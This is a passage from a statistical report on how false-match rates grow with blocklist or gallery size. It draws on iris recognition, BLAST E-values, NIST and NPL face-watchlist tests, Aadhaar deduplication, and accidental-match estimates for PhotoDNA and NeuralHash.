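Raising the threshold also rejects some true matches. Suppose true matches have scores that are normal with a standard deviation of 1, on the same scale as the benign scores. Recall at the three thresholds then depends on their average score:

| Average score of true matches | 1 entry (threshold 3.09) | 1,000 entries (4.75) | 1,000,000 entries (6.00) |
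|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 23% | 2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89% | 50% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |

A filter whose true matches have an average score of 6 does very well in a test with one blocklist entry, but misses half of them with a million entries. Another tenfold growth in the blocklist would lower the share it catches from 50% to 36%. When true matches average 8, the same growth lowers that share by only about three percentage points. The loss is small while the threshold stays well below nearly all the true-match scores, but becomes large once the threshold reaches the middle of them.

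If the threshold stayed at 3.09, the filter would keep its 99.8% recall, but with 1,000 entries it would flag 63% of benign queries. Moving the threshold too far would sacrifice recall unnecessarily. In the middle row, the exponential fit that gave 6.92 would cut recall from 50% to 18%.

As the threshold rises, the filter first misses heavily cropped pictures and thoroughly reworded prompts, which are the reason for using a similarity filter at all. Exact copies have the highest possible score, so the filter catches them at any threshold.

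More information per item can widen the gap between true and accidental matches. Friedman simulated people described by a set of independent measurements. With ten measurements each, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from about 58% with 1,000 people to below 15% with 64,000. Adding measurements prevented the fall, and the number needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of people. The extra measurements helped mainly by narrowing the spread of strangers' scores. Tests on real faces, with up to 10,000 people, showed the same pattern. But the simulated measurements were uncorrelated by design, while another coordinate in an embedding may largely repeat the existing ones.

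In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) doubt that one threshold can suit a growing gallery, and instead fit a separate tail model to each enrolled person.

### Iris codes: a threshold that tightens with the database

Daugman's iris recognition software has the kind of tail that a long list needs. An iris code has 2,048 bits, and codes from different eyes disagree in about half of them. Neighboring bits are correlated, so the share that disagrees varies more than it would for 2,048 tosses of a fair coin. If that share has mean p and standard deviation σ, the equivalent number of independent tosses, or degrees of freedom, is

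p(1 − p) / σ²

In a database of West African irises, σ was 0.0331, which corresponds to 228 coin tosses. The usual figure is about 245, according to Daugman. The chance of getting fewer than 30% heads in 245 tosses is less than one in a billion, so the software can accept a match even when 30% of the bits disagree.

Below a distance of about 0.31, each further 0.01 cuts the predicted false match rate almost tenfold. The rates that NIST measured in its 1.2 trillion comparisons were close to the predictions:

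| Largest accepted distance | Predicted false match rate | Rate measured by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1 in 556,000 | 1 in 476,000 |
| 0.32 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 24 million |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.28 | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

Searching a list of 1,000 irises with a threshold of 0.30 is predicted to produce a false match in about one search in a million. For a list of 100,000, a threshold of 0.28 gives the same predicted rate. The software sets the threshold automatically, using a formula based on the size of the list. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* therefore warns against multiplying the often-quoted rate of one in a million by the size of the list, because that rate is for the whole search and the threshold has already been adjusted for it.

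The number of searches also matters if the aim is to avoid any false match. Daugman, in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, multiplies the database size by the number of searches in a given period, then looks up the threshold for that many comparisons. Comparing all 60 million people in the United Kingdom with one another would take about 1.8 × 10^15 comparisons, for which the recommended distance threshold is 0.22. The predicted false match rate at that threshold is 1 in 5 × 10^15, which gives 0.36 expected false matches, or a 30% chance of at least one if false matches occur independently. The predicted rate is an extrapolation, since the closest pair in the 200 billion comparisons it is based on had a distance of about 0.26.

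Those comparisons came from a working blocklist. The United Arab Emirates checked arriving travelers against a watchlist of about 316,000 people, making some 7 billion iris comparisons a day. The Abu Dhabi police reported that other evidence had eventually confirmed every match. At a distance of 0.302, Daugman observed one false match in 8 million comparisons, a much higher rate than the one in 2 billion that NIST later measured at 0.30. Part of the reason is probably that strangers' distances varied more in the Emirates, with a standard deviation of 0.0214 compared with about 0.020 in earlier tests.

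This difference matters because the lookup rule works only if strangers' scores have the same distribution everywhere. *Searching for doppelgängers* explains that such a universal distribution would be useful because a developer could convert any score into a false match probability, and then into an error rate for a search of any size. If the same threshold can be more than a hundred times less strict in one database than in another, the developer needs to measure the tail on local data first.

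Fat tails can come from mixing reliable and unreliable comparisons. In iris recognition, eyelids and lashes hide part of the iris, so some comparisons use 1,000 bits and others only 400. Using fewer bits makes an extreme score more likely by chance, just as a short run of coin tosses is more likely to be lopsided. Daugman found in *New Methods in Iris Recognition* that at a distance of 0.285, a false match was a thousand times more likely with 400 bits than with 1,000. The least reliable comparisons produce most of the extreme scores, so they determine how strict the threshold has to be.

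Daugman corrected for comparisons with few available bits by shrinking each score's deviation from 0.5 in proportion to the square root of the number of bits. On a small test set, this roughly doubled the share of true matches missed. Across the 200 billion comparisons, it cut false matches by a factor of about 2,000 at strict thresholds. A developer with only the small test set would have rejected the correction, even though it was necessary for the large database.

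The recall lost by tightening the threshold depends mostly on the camera. With a poor camera, distances between two pictures of the same eye averaged 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.065. With a good one, they averaged 0.019, with a standard deviation of 0.039. If these distances were normally distributed, tightening the threshold from 0.33 to 0.22 would raise the share of missed matches from 0.04% to 4.5% with the poor camera and leave it practically at zero with the good one. Distances between different people's eyes were almost the same with both cameras, so a better camera lets the same software search a much longer list.

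In NIST's tests, lowering the false match rate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 less than doubled the share of missed matches. Daugman at first expected fewer than 1% misses at the very strict threshold of 0.22, given good cameras and cooperative people. The later *New Methods* paper says systems would have to tolerate difficult images better to achieve this.

### BLAST: a score that already counts the database

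BLAST is a program that biologists use to search databases of DNA and protein sequences for relatives of a new sequence. It looks for local alignments, which are stretches of the two sequences that resemble each other, and gives each a score S. Longer databases produce more high scores by accident, just as longer blocklists do. BLAST handles this by reporting an E-value alongside the score. The E-value is the number of alignments scoring at least S that chance alone would be expected to produce in the whole search:

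E = Kmn·e^(−λS)

Here m is the length of the query, n is the total length of the database, and K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system and the composition of the sequences. The formula comes from work by Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores* explains that doubling either length doubles the opportunities for a chance alignment. It also explains that an alignment that scores 2x has to reach x twice in a row, so the expected number of chance alignments falls exponentially with the score.

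Rescaling S into a "bit score" S′ absorbs both constants:

E = mn × 2^(−S′)

Suppose a biologist searches a database of one billion amino acids for matches to a protein of 250 amino acids, and the best alignment has a bit score of 50. Then mn is 2.5 × 10^11, 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15, and E is about 0.00022. If the database grows tenfold, the E-value of the same alignment rises to about 0.0022. If the biologist accepts only E-values below 0.001, they would now reject the alignment, although neither sequence has changed.

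Keeping the E-value cutoff fixed therefore raises the score threshold automatically. In this example, the minimum bit score rises from 47.8 to 51.2. Each tenfold growth in the database adds the same log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because the tail of the score distribution is exponential. An E-value is an expected count, so it can exceed 1. The chance of at least one accidental alignment is 1 − e^(−E), which is 95% when E is 3 and almost equal to E when E is below 0.01.

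A blocklist could report its matches in the same way if its scores had a tail as well understood as BLAST's. The theory behind the E-value is solid for local alignments without gaps, provided that random pairs of letters score below zero on average. For alignments with gaps, it is supported mainly by computer experiments. For global alignments, which match two sequences from end to end, very little is known about the tail, and NCBI warns against using the normal curve to convert a score's standard deviations above the mean into a probability. If a score is higher than those of 100 random alignments, one can reliably say only that its probability is likely below 1%. Scores from a learned embedding are closer to those of global alignments, because no theory predicts their tail either.

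Even BLAST's formula fails on some ordinary sequences. Up to a quarter of the amino acids in proteins lie in stretches made up mostly of a few kinds of amino acid, and two such stretches can score very highly without being related. These stretches are like benign queries that match a large part of a blocklist. BLAST filters them out before it searches, because no correction for database size would remove the false matches they cause.

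## Do face watchlists behave as the formula predicts?

Most face watchlists probably behave as the binomial formula predicts, because most face search algorithms compare the query with each entry separately. According to NIST, some of the others keep the false positive rate constant as the list grows. NIST links to an example of each kind, a SenseTime algorithm whose rate rises linearly and an NEC algorithm whose rate does not. Finding out which kind a product is requires testing it on lists of several lengths, but the best-known British figures for police watchlists come from a test of one very long list, from which the testers calculated the rates for shorter ones.

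### Galleries of up to 12 million faces

NIST has run the largest public tests. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) enrolled American police mugshots, one per person, in five galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people. They then searched the galleries for about 331,000 people who were not enrolled and about 155,000 who were. NIST does not release the images, so developers cannot tune their algorithms to them. The 12-million-person gallery is still in use, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had ranked first on it.

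With 12 million people enrolled, the two most accurate algorithms of 2021 missed few true matches until the threshold was strict enough to allow a false positive in only about one search in 400. An algorithm that makes every comparison performs almost 4 trillion of them in this test. One false positive in 400 searches is 828 in all, so the per-comparison false match rate is about 1 in 5 billion. If the algorithm follows the formula, the same threshold gives these rates for NIST's five gallery sizes:

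| People in the gallery | Searches with a false positive |
|---|---|
| 640,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1.6 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| 6 million | 1 in 800 |
| 12 million | 1 in 400 |

Only the last row is a NIST figure, and the others are calculated. For an algorithm whose rate stays constant, every row would be 1 in 400.

An operator who wants fewer false positives has to raise the threshold, which at this scale causes many more misses. With no threshold, the best algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. When Grother and colleagues allowed a false positive in one search in 1,000, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found, and nearly all the others missed more than 8%.

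A second NIST test shows the price of a longer list more directly, because it held the false positive rate steady and let recall vary. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated airports that check travelers' faces instead of boarding passes. A gallery of 420 people stood for one flight, and a gallery of 42,000 for a central checkpoint. In both cases they set the threshold so that one search in 3,333 for a person who was not enrolled would produce a match. These are the shares of enrolled travelers that four of the 29 algorithms missed, with one stored photo per person:

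| Algorithm | 420 people | 42,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWalk-HR-000 | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| IDEMIA-008 | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| NEC-003 | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Neurotechnology-008 | 0.59% | 4.12% |

Making the gallery a hundred times longer and raising the threshold to compensate often tripled the misses, which is a modest loss if the algorithm is good. Leaving the threshold alone would have been worse, because by the formula the false positive rate would have risen from one search in 3,333 to one in 34.

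The choice of algorithm mattered more than the length of the list. CloudWalk's missed fewer people in a gallery of 42,000 than NEC's did in a gallery of 420. Storing several photos of each traveler also helped. With an average of about six, the most accurate algorithm missed 0.02% of travelers in the small gallery, against 0.13% with one. (For a blocklist, extra photos are extra entries, so they can also add false positives.)

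### Twins, lookalikes and people listed twice

Misses rise steeply at the strictest thresholds because some strangers score as high as true matches. Grother and colleagues attribute these high scores to lookalikes, twins and people enrolled under two identities. They tested twins by adding one of each pair to a gallery of 640,000 and searching for the other. The enrolled twin's score very often exceeded even a threshold that allowed a false positive in only one search in 1,000, though many algorithms rejected fraternal twins of different sexes.

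The chance that a person's twin is on a list grows in proportion to the list's size, so false matches to twins grow linearly, as the formula predicts. Suppose 3% of Americans have a twin and a gallery holds 12 million of about 330 million people. If twins were enrolled independently, the gallery would contain the searched person's twin in roughly one search in 900. This estimate is very rough, since the arrests of twins may be related and twins were rarer when today's adults were born, but it is close to the rate at which the algorithms had trouble. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy, works poorly against these matches because a threshold high enough to reject a twin also rejects many true matches.

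Some of the measured false positives may be correct matches, because the test data can list one person under two identities. Grother and colleagues examined 1,839 of the highest-scoring pairs of supposedly different people. They found it very hard to tell twins and lookalikes from one person with two records, and removed only 57 clear errors, including 14 tattoos of faces and six T-shirts showing Bob Marley or Che Guevara. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 331 searches in this test return a false positive, so a few dozen undetected duplicates would noticeably inflate the rate.

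### Stable comparisons and growing search errors

The stable error curves that Friedman found, mentioned earlier, don't contradict this, because they show shares of comparisons, not of searches. The real mugshots in that study came from 13,004 people, each described by features from FaceNet, a face recognition network developed at Google. Friedman compared everyone's first photo with everyone's second.

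At one threshold Friedman checked, which accepts 0.001% of false pairs, the share of true pairs rejected barely changed with gallery size. But if the comparisons were independent, a search at that threshold would produce a false positive 1.0% of the time with 1,000 people in the gallery and 9.5% of the time with 10,000. A developer who saw only the stable rejection rate might conclude that the system was ready for a list ten times longer.

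NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores, while Friedman found no such rise. The same distinction explains the difference, since NIST was describing the top of each search's candidate list and Friedman all comparisons.

### British police tests: measured or scaled?

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested two live facial recognition products for the police. In the summer of 2022, its volunteers, mostly actors and film extras with some police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. NPL then replayed the video against roughly 180,000 custody photos, a list about ten times longer than the one the Metropolitan Police used in Ilford. A match between a volunteer and one of these photos counted as a false alert.

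Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) reports that NEC's NeoFace, at its default threshold of 0.60, recognized 89% of volunteers who were on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passes with 10,000 entries on the list, or 1 in 60,000 with 1,000. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports false-alert rates of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 entries and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

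According to the reports, NPL tested only the long list and calculated these four false alert rates by dividing the result, assuming that the rate is proportional to N. Corsight's system produced seven false alerts in 3,988 passes, or 1 in 570, with about 180,000 entries. Dividing by 10 gives 1 in 5,700, and by 100 gives 1 in 57,000. The NEC figures come from 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes with 178,000 entries. The tests therefore cannot confirm that false positives grow linearly, because the short-list figures assume it.

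NPL had a good reason to scale, because at a rate of 1 in 57,000 it would have needed about 570,000 passes to collect ten false alerts. The video also showed an estimated 132,000 members of the public, but NPL discarded their alerts because it could not tell which were false.

For Corsight, NPL reported results at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False alerts | Measured rate, 180,000 entries | Calculated rate, 18,000 entries |
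|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts, so the tail of strangers' scores is close to exponential over this range. If false alerts grow linearly with list length, a list ten times longer needs a threshold about 11.6 points higher to keep their number constant. Starting from a threshold of 45, that increase would lower recall from 94% to about 89%. Starting from 55, it would raise the threshold to about 67, which is past the end of the table, where recall is already down to 83%.

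The scaled figures look more precise than they are. Only three people caused the seven false alerts at threshold 55, and the rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of them in about ten passes. If we count each person, rather than each alert, as one independent event, a 95% range for the "1 in 5,700" rate is about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 28,000.

Her case also shows that an average false alert rate can hide large differences between watchlists. If one lookalike photo caused all five alerts, a randomly chosen tenth of the list would have a one in ten chance of including it. The system would stop her on half her walks if the photo was included and never if it wasn't. Averaged over many such lists, her false alert rate would still fall tenfold, as NPL assumed.

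If several photos match the same person, scaling gives too low a rate for the short list. This happened in Mansfield's test of still photographs with the same NEC algorithm, where one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different people. If each of the five had one photo on the list, a random selection of 10,000 of the 178,000 photos would include at least one of them 25% of the time, whereas dividing by 17.8 would give 6%. Repeated photos of one person have a similar effect. The custody photos came from only about 116,000 people, and a short random sample would contain proportionally fewer repeats. If a person's photos always matched together, the true rate with 18,000 entries could be about 50% higher than the scaled rate.

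The error could be larger if the product is one of the minority of algorithms for which NIST found nonlinear growth. NIST's example is an NEC algorithm, though not necessarily the one in NeoFace V4, which NPL tested. If NeoFace held its false positive rate constant, the rate with 10,000 entries would be the measured 0.30%, or 1 in 330 passes, rather than 1 in 6,000. The Metropolitan Police's record of about ten false alerts in three million faces is reassuring about the system as the force uses it, but it doesn't show how the rate grows with the watchlist. At the force's stricter threshold of 0.64, NPL saw no false alerts even with 178,000 entries.

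The software version can matter more than any of this. Mansfield cites an earlier evaluation of NeoFace in which lists of only 2,000 to 4,000 entries produced false alerts for about 1 person in 1,000, with 72% recall. The newer version's false-alert rate, scaled to 3,000 entries, is about 1 in 20,000.

### Who is on the list

NIST extends the formula to allow for the fact that an entry mostly adds risk for people who resemble it. Divide people into groups, and let FMR(i, j) be the chance that a person from group i falsely matches one entry from group j. If the list has n(j) entries from group j, then

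false positive rate for group i = 1 − product over all j of [1 − FMR(i, j)]^n(j)

When the rates are small, this is nearly a sum:

false positive rate for group i ≈ sum over all j of FMR(i, j) × n(j)

Take two groups, A and B, and a list of 10,000 people. Suppose a person falsely matches one in a million entries from their own group and one in 10 million from the other.

| List | False positive rate for A | False positive rate for B |
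|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from A, 5,000 from B | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 9,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 0.91% | 0.19% |
| 9,000 from A, 2,000 from B | 0.92% | 0.29% |

In the second row, members of A are almost five times as likely as members of B to cause a false alert, although the algorithm treats the groups identically. The third row adds 1,000 entries from B, which raises B's rate by about half and A's by 1%, so the list's overall growth of 10% is a poor guide to either group's risk.

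The overall false positive rate also depends on the makeup of the crowd. With the second list, the rate is 0.84% for a crowd that is 90% A and 0.26% for a crowd that is 90% B. A police force that moved its cameras from a mostly B area to a mostly A area could triple its false alerts without changing the list or the threshold.

If the match rate were the same within and between groups, the sum would reduce to N times that rate, and the list's composition wouldn't matter. NIST says experts widely consider this true of fingerprints and irises. If people instead matched only within their own group, A's rate on the second list would be 0.9% and B's 0.1%. Faces fall between these two cases. NIST found that even matches between the sexes are fairly common among people aged 12 to 20, so counting only a person's own group would miss some of the risk.

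Real algorithms also have match rates that vary within different groups. NPL's long list had about 30,000 photos from each of six groups, so unequal representation cannot explain the differences NPL found. With Corsight's threshold at 45, the false alert rate was 5.0% for Black women, 1.8% for Black men, about 0.7% for Asian women and men, 0.2% for white men and zero for white women. The differences were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55, where there were only seven alerts and the test was unlikely to detect them.

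The length of the list can determine whether such a difference breaches a standard. British police guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. With Corsight's threshold at 50, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured a rate of 2.67% for Black women on the long list. NPL judged the system inequitable at this threshold for a list of 18,000 entries, where the scaled rate is 1 in 375, but equitable for 1,800 entries, where it is about 1 in 3,700. Both judgments are uncertain because the standard error of the 2.67% is 1.73 percentage points.

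Mansfield also estimated what NEC's algorithm would do with lists that reflect actual arrests. One imaginary list had 10,000 entries in the proportions of the Metropolitan Police's arrests, and the other had 1,000 in the proportions of South Wales Police's. For each group of volunteers, Mansfield counted the false matches with each group on the long list, scaled each count by the number of such people on the imaginary list, and added them up. This is NIST's sum with measured numbers in it. At a threshold of 0.56, the estimated false positive rates were:

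| Person searched for | London list, 10,000 entries | South Wales list, 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 1 in 920 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Black man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| White man | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

In South Wales, the estimated rate falls more than a hundredfold for Black women but less than sixfold for white men, who go from the lowest rate in the table to the highest. If both lists had the same composition, every rate would fall tenfold. The exact ratios are unreliable, because only 17 volunteers had any false match at this threshold, but the shift is in the direction the formula predicts for a list with few Black people and many white men. Mansfield suggests that police could run the same kind of calculation on a specific watchlist before deploying it.

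### Aadhaar: extrapolating to a nation

Aadhaar, the Indian identity program described earlier, searches a far larger gallery for duplicates, using each applicant's ten fingerprints and two irises. In *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012), the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the program, reported a false positive rate of 0.057% with 84 million people in the gallery. At a million applications a day, staff had to review the cases of about 570 innocent applicants daily. UIDAI concluded that the system could handle the whole population without a significant loss of accuracy.

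*Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (Mathews, 2016) disputed this and estimated that with 1.2 billion people enrolled, one person in 121 would falsely match somebody else. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. A rate of 0.057% with 84 million people implies a per-comparison rate of about 1 in 147 billion. With 1.2 billion people, the per-query rate would be 0.81%, or 1 in 123, and enrolling all of them would produce about 4.9 million false pairs.

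The disagreement depends on whether the threshold stays fixed and whether the false-match rate grows linearly with database size. If the growth exponent were 0.5, the rate at 1.2 billion would be only about 0.22%, and a stricter threshold could lower it further but would miss more duplicates. We cannot tell which case holds from a single measurement at 84 million. Even at the higher rate, a false match need not prevent anyone from getting an identity number, provided that staff review it correctly. At a million applications a day, though, they would have to review about 8,100 false matches a day instead of 570.

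## How often do image-matching and deduplication systems match the wrong item?

The Indian identity authority published the size of the gallery used to measure its false positive rate, so critics could argue about how the rate would change as the gallery grew. The two best-known accuracy figures for image matching, for PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, don't include a list size.

### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

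Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, in 2009. Hundreds of companies use it to find known child sexual abuse material. In written testimony to a US House committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) put its expected error rate at about 1 in 50 billion but gave no method, threshold or list size. The European Commission repeated the number in 2023 as an upper limit "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the Commission's figure to this testimony and found no independent evaluation that confirms it (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, USENIX Security 2026).

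The one-in-50-billion figure predates the testimony and began as a design target. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wrote that any such technology would have to recognize at least 99% of abuse images, take less than two milliseconds per image, and misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. Somebody may have tested PhotoDNA against that target later, but to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one benign image in 50 billion matches, they would have had to run about 150 billion benign images without a false match.

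The target of 1 in 50 billion could be a rate per query or per comparison. Farid put Facebook's uploads at about a billion a day. At that volume, a per-query rate would produce one false match every 50 days, while a per-comparison rate would produce about 240,000 a day if the list were as long as NCMEC's, which has 12.1 million entries. The 2008 wording, about misclassifying an image, fits the per-query reading better. But a per-query rate holds only for a particular list length, and the target didn't include one.

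### Apple's test of NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to use its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known abuse images. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Apple (2021) had tested the hash by matching 100 million ordinary photographs against a list made from NCMEC's collection. The test produced three false positives, which human reviewers confirmed. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none.

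Apple's figure is much better evidence than the PhotoDNA figure because it is clearly a per-query rate and comes with counts. With only three false matches, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.6 to 9 in 100 million. But Apple didn't state how many entries its list had, so nobody can work out what the rate would be on another list.

If the tested list had a million entries, three false positives in 100 million photographs would imply a rate of 3 in 100 trillion per comparison, and a list of 12.1 million entries would wrongly match about 1 photograph in 2.8 million. If the tested list had only 100,000 entries, the per-comparison rate would be ten times higher, and the 12.1-million-entry list would wrongly match about 1 photograph in 275,000. Both forecasts also assume that the false-positive rate per photograph grows linearly with list size.

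Apple assumed a worst case of one false positive in a million photographs, about 33 times the measured rate, and would have taken no action until an account had 30 matches. The blog Educated Guesswork called this a fairly reasonable procedure as long as nobody makes images to fool the hash. Apple also planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organizations in different jurisdictions, which would have made the list shorter than either organization's own. If the false positive rate grew linearly with the length of the list, though, a list about 33 times as long as the one tested would have reached Apple's worst-case rate.

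Although the pornography test was 200 times smaller than the main test, it is important because legal pornography probably resembles the forbidden images more than holiday snapshots do. Zero false positives in 500,000 images is compatible with a true rate as high as 6 in a million, six times Apple's worst case. Even at a true rate of exactly one in a million, the most likely result would have been zero false positives.

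### Accidental matches among 200,000 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to a real blocklist, so they looked for accidental matches within two large collections of harmless pictures. One held 202,599 images without people, and the other held the same number of photographs of celebrities' faces. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA from leaked code. They compared the hashes within each collection and inspected the images that matched to separate accidental matches from real duplicates. They counted doubtful cases as duplicates, so their count of accidental matches may be too low.

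Among the images without people, neither hash produced any accidental match. The faces did worse:

| Hash and matching rule | Accidental pairs among faces | Known duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 12 | about two-thirds |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 18% |

NeuralHash missed many duplicates partly because the test required identical codes. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple's design also allowed near matches, which would catch more duplicates but produce more accidental matches. PhotoDNA always matches images by the distance between their codes, and Microsoft has not published its threshold. The thresholds of 150 and 175 come from earlier research that found no false matches below 200. In the larger collection of faces, the closest accidental pair was 144 apart. Raising the threshold from 150 to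 175 found about 300 more of the 4,629 known duplicates and added 31 accidental pairs.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results. The researchers also confirmed, after discussions with Microsoft, that the PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. A newer NeuralHash, which Apple put on Macs around the end of 2023, again produced 12 accidental matches among the faces and none among the other images.

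Face images are more prone to false matches because their hashes vary less. NeuralHash codes have 96 bits. In a sample of 30,000 images without people, each bit was 1 in 35% to 65% of the images, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. A bit that usually has the same value is less useful for distinguishing images. If a bit is 1 in 80% of images, two unrelated images agree on it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an evenly split bit.

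Lopsided bits explain only a small part of the problem, however. If the bits were lopsided but independent, the first accidental match should have come after about 12 trillion faces, but it came after about 70,000. The bits also vary together, and a bit that largely repeats another adds little information. For faces, 14% of all pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for images without people.

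### From accidental matches to effective bits

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarized these results as an effective length, which is the number of bits in an ideal random hash that would produce accidental matches equally often. With an ideal hash of n bits, two unrelated images match with probability 2^(−n). In a collection of N different images, let q be the number that match at least one other by accident. Then the expected share of such images is

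q/N = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^(N−1)

Solving for n gives

n = −log₂[1 − (1 − q/N)^(1/(N−1))]

When q is small, the expression in square brackets is approximately q / (N(N − 1)). Removing the known duplicates from the collection of faces leaves 197,970 images. NeuralHash's 12 accidental pairs involve 24 of them, so the chance that two faces match is 24 / (197,970 × 197,969), or about 1 in 1.6 billion. That is 2^(−30.6), and the researchers give the effective length as 30.7 bits. On these faces, the 96-bit hash produces accidental matches about as often as an ideal 31-bit hash would.

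PhotoDNA's codes have 1,152 bits, but their effective length is 34.2 bits at a distance of 150 and 29.2 at 175. The 34.2 estimate is based on a single accidental pair, so the true value could be between about 32 and 40. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give no effective length for PDQ, an open-source image hash that Facebook released in 2019, but they cite earlier studies that found similar, milder weaknesses in it.

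The formula for q/N is the binomial model with p equal to 2^(−n). Each image is in effect a query against a list of the N − 1 others, so q/N is a per-query false positive rate for a list of that length. It is not the birthday probability, which concerns the collection as a whole. These are the researchers' estimates for longer lists:

| Entries in the list | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, up to 150 | PhotoDNA, up to 175 |
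|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| 10 million | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 5.5% | 0.51% | 16.1% |

(For the last figure, an effective length of 29.2 bits gives about 15%.)

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the rows as numbers of hashes in a set. The set here is the blocklist, not the uploads that a service scans, because the rate depends on the length of the blocklist. If a service used NeuralHash to check 100 million face photographs against a list of a million entries, the rate would be 0.06%, or about 60,000 false matches, not 5.5 million. With a list as long as NCMEC's, the same effective lengths give 0.7% for NeuralHash, and 0.06% or 1.9% for PhotoDNA, depending on the threshold.

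The rates in the table are calculated for an ideal hash, which has a growth exponent of 1, so they grow linearly until they get high. The researchers checked this pattern in their own data. NeuralHash produced too few accidental matches on unmodified faces for a useful comparison, so they repeated the test with only 56 of its 96 bits, which produced many more. The number of matches closely followed the formula, as it did for PhotoDNA at distances of 175 and 220. This supports roughly linear growth up to about 200,000 images. The National Physical Laboratory had assumed linear growth in its tests of face watchlists but could not confirm it. The last row of the table extrapolates 500 times further. If some faces are much more prone to accidental matches than others, growth will slow and the true rates will be lower than those in the table.

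### How far are the claims from the measurements?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target of 1 in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. They are right, at least for faces, if the target means the chance that a queried image falsely matches any entry on the list. When distances of up to 150 counted as matches and the list had about 198,000 entries, 1 face in 99,000 had an accidental match, about 500,000 times the target rate.

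If the target of 1 in 50 billion is a rate per comparison, the stricter threshold comes close to meeting it. The 197,970 faces form about 20 billion pairs, and one pair matched by accident, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of 1 in 50 billion. At a threshold of 175, the rate was about 1 in 610 million, roughly 80 times too high. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from people repeating a per-comparison rate as if it applied to whole images. Nobody outside Microsoft can settle this without knowing how the company arrived at the figure, if it ever measured it.

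The measurements have serious limits. The pictures are mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white, and the test compared portraits with other portraits, while a real filter compares all kinds of uploads with abuse images. At an effective length of 31 bits, Apple's rate of 3 in 100 million would imply a list of only about 50 entries, but NCMEC's collection is far larger. Ordinary photographs must therefore match abuse images much more rarely than celebrity portraits match one another. A service whose users upload mostly portraits could still see rates well above Apple's.

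The test on images without people also can't rule out accidental matches. It found none in about 20 billion comparisons, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 7 billion comparisons, which would be 0.18% per query against a list of 12.1 million entries. Measuring the rate on a real list would require testing one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organizations that hold abuse material to help with such a test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

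They compare their estimates with one figure from practice, the 0.12% false positive rate after appeals that Meta reported for 2024, and consider it in line with their results for PhotoDNA. The agreement is probably a coincidence. Users can appeal only if the service has acted against them, so Meta's figure is most likely the share of removals that it later reversed, which is closer to one minus precision than to a per-query rate. A per-query rate of 0.12% would produce 1.2 million false matches a day if users uploaded a billion images daily. A count based on appeals also leaves out people who were wrongly flagged but didn't appeal.

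### Near-duplicate pages on the web

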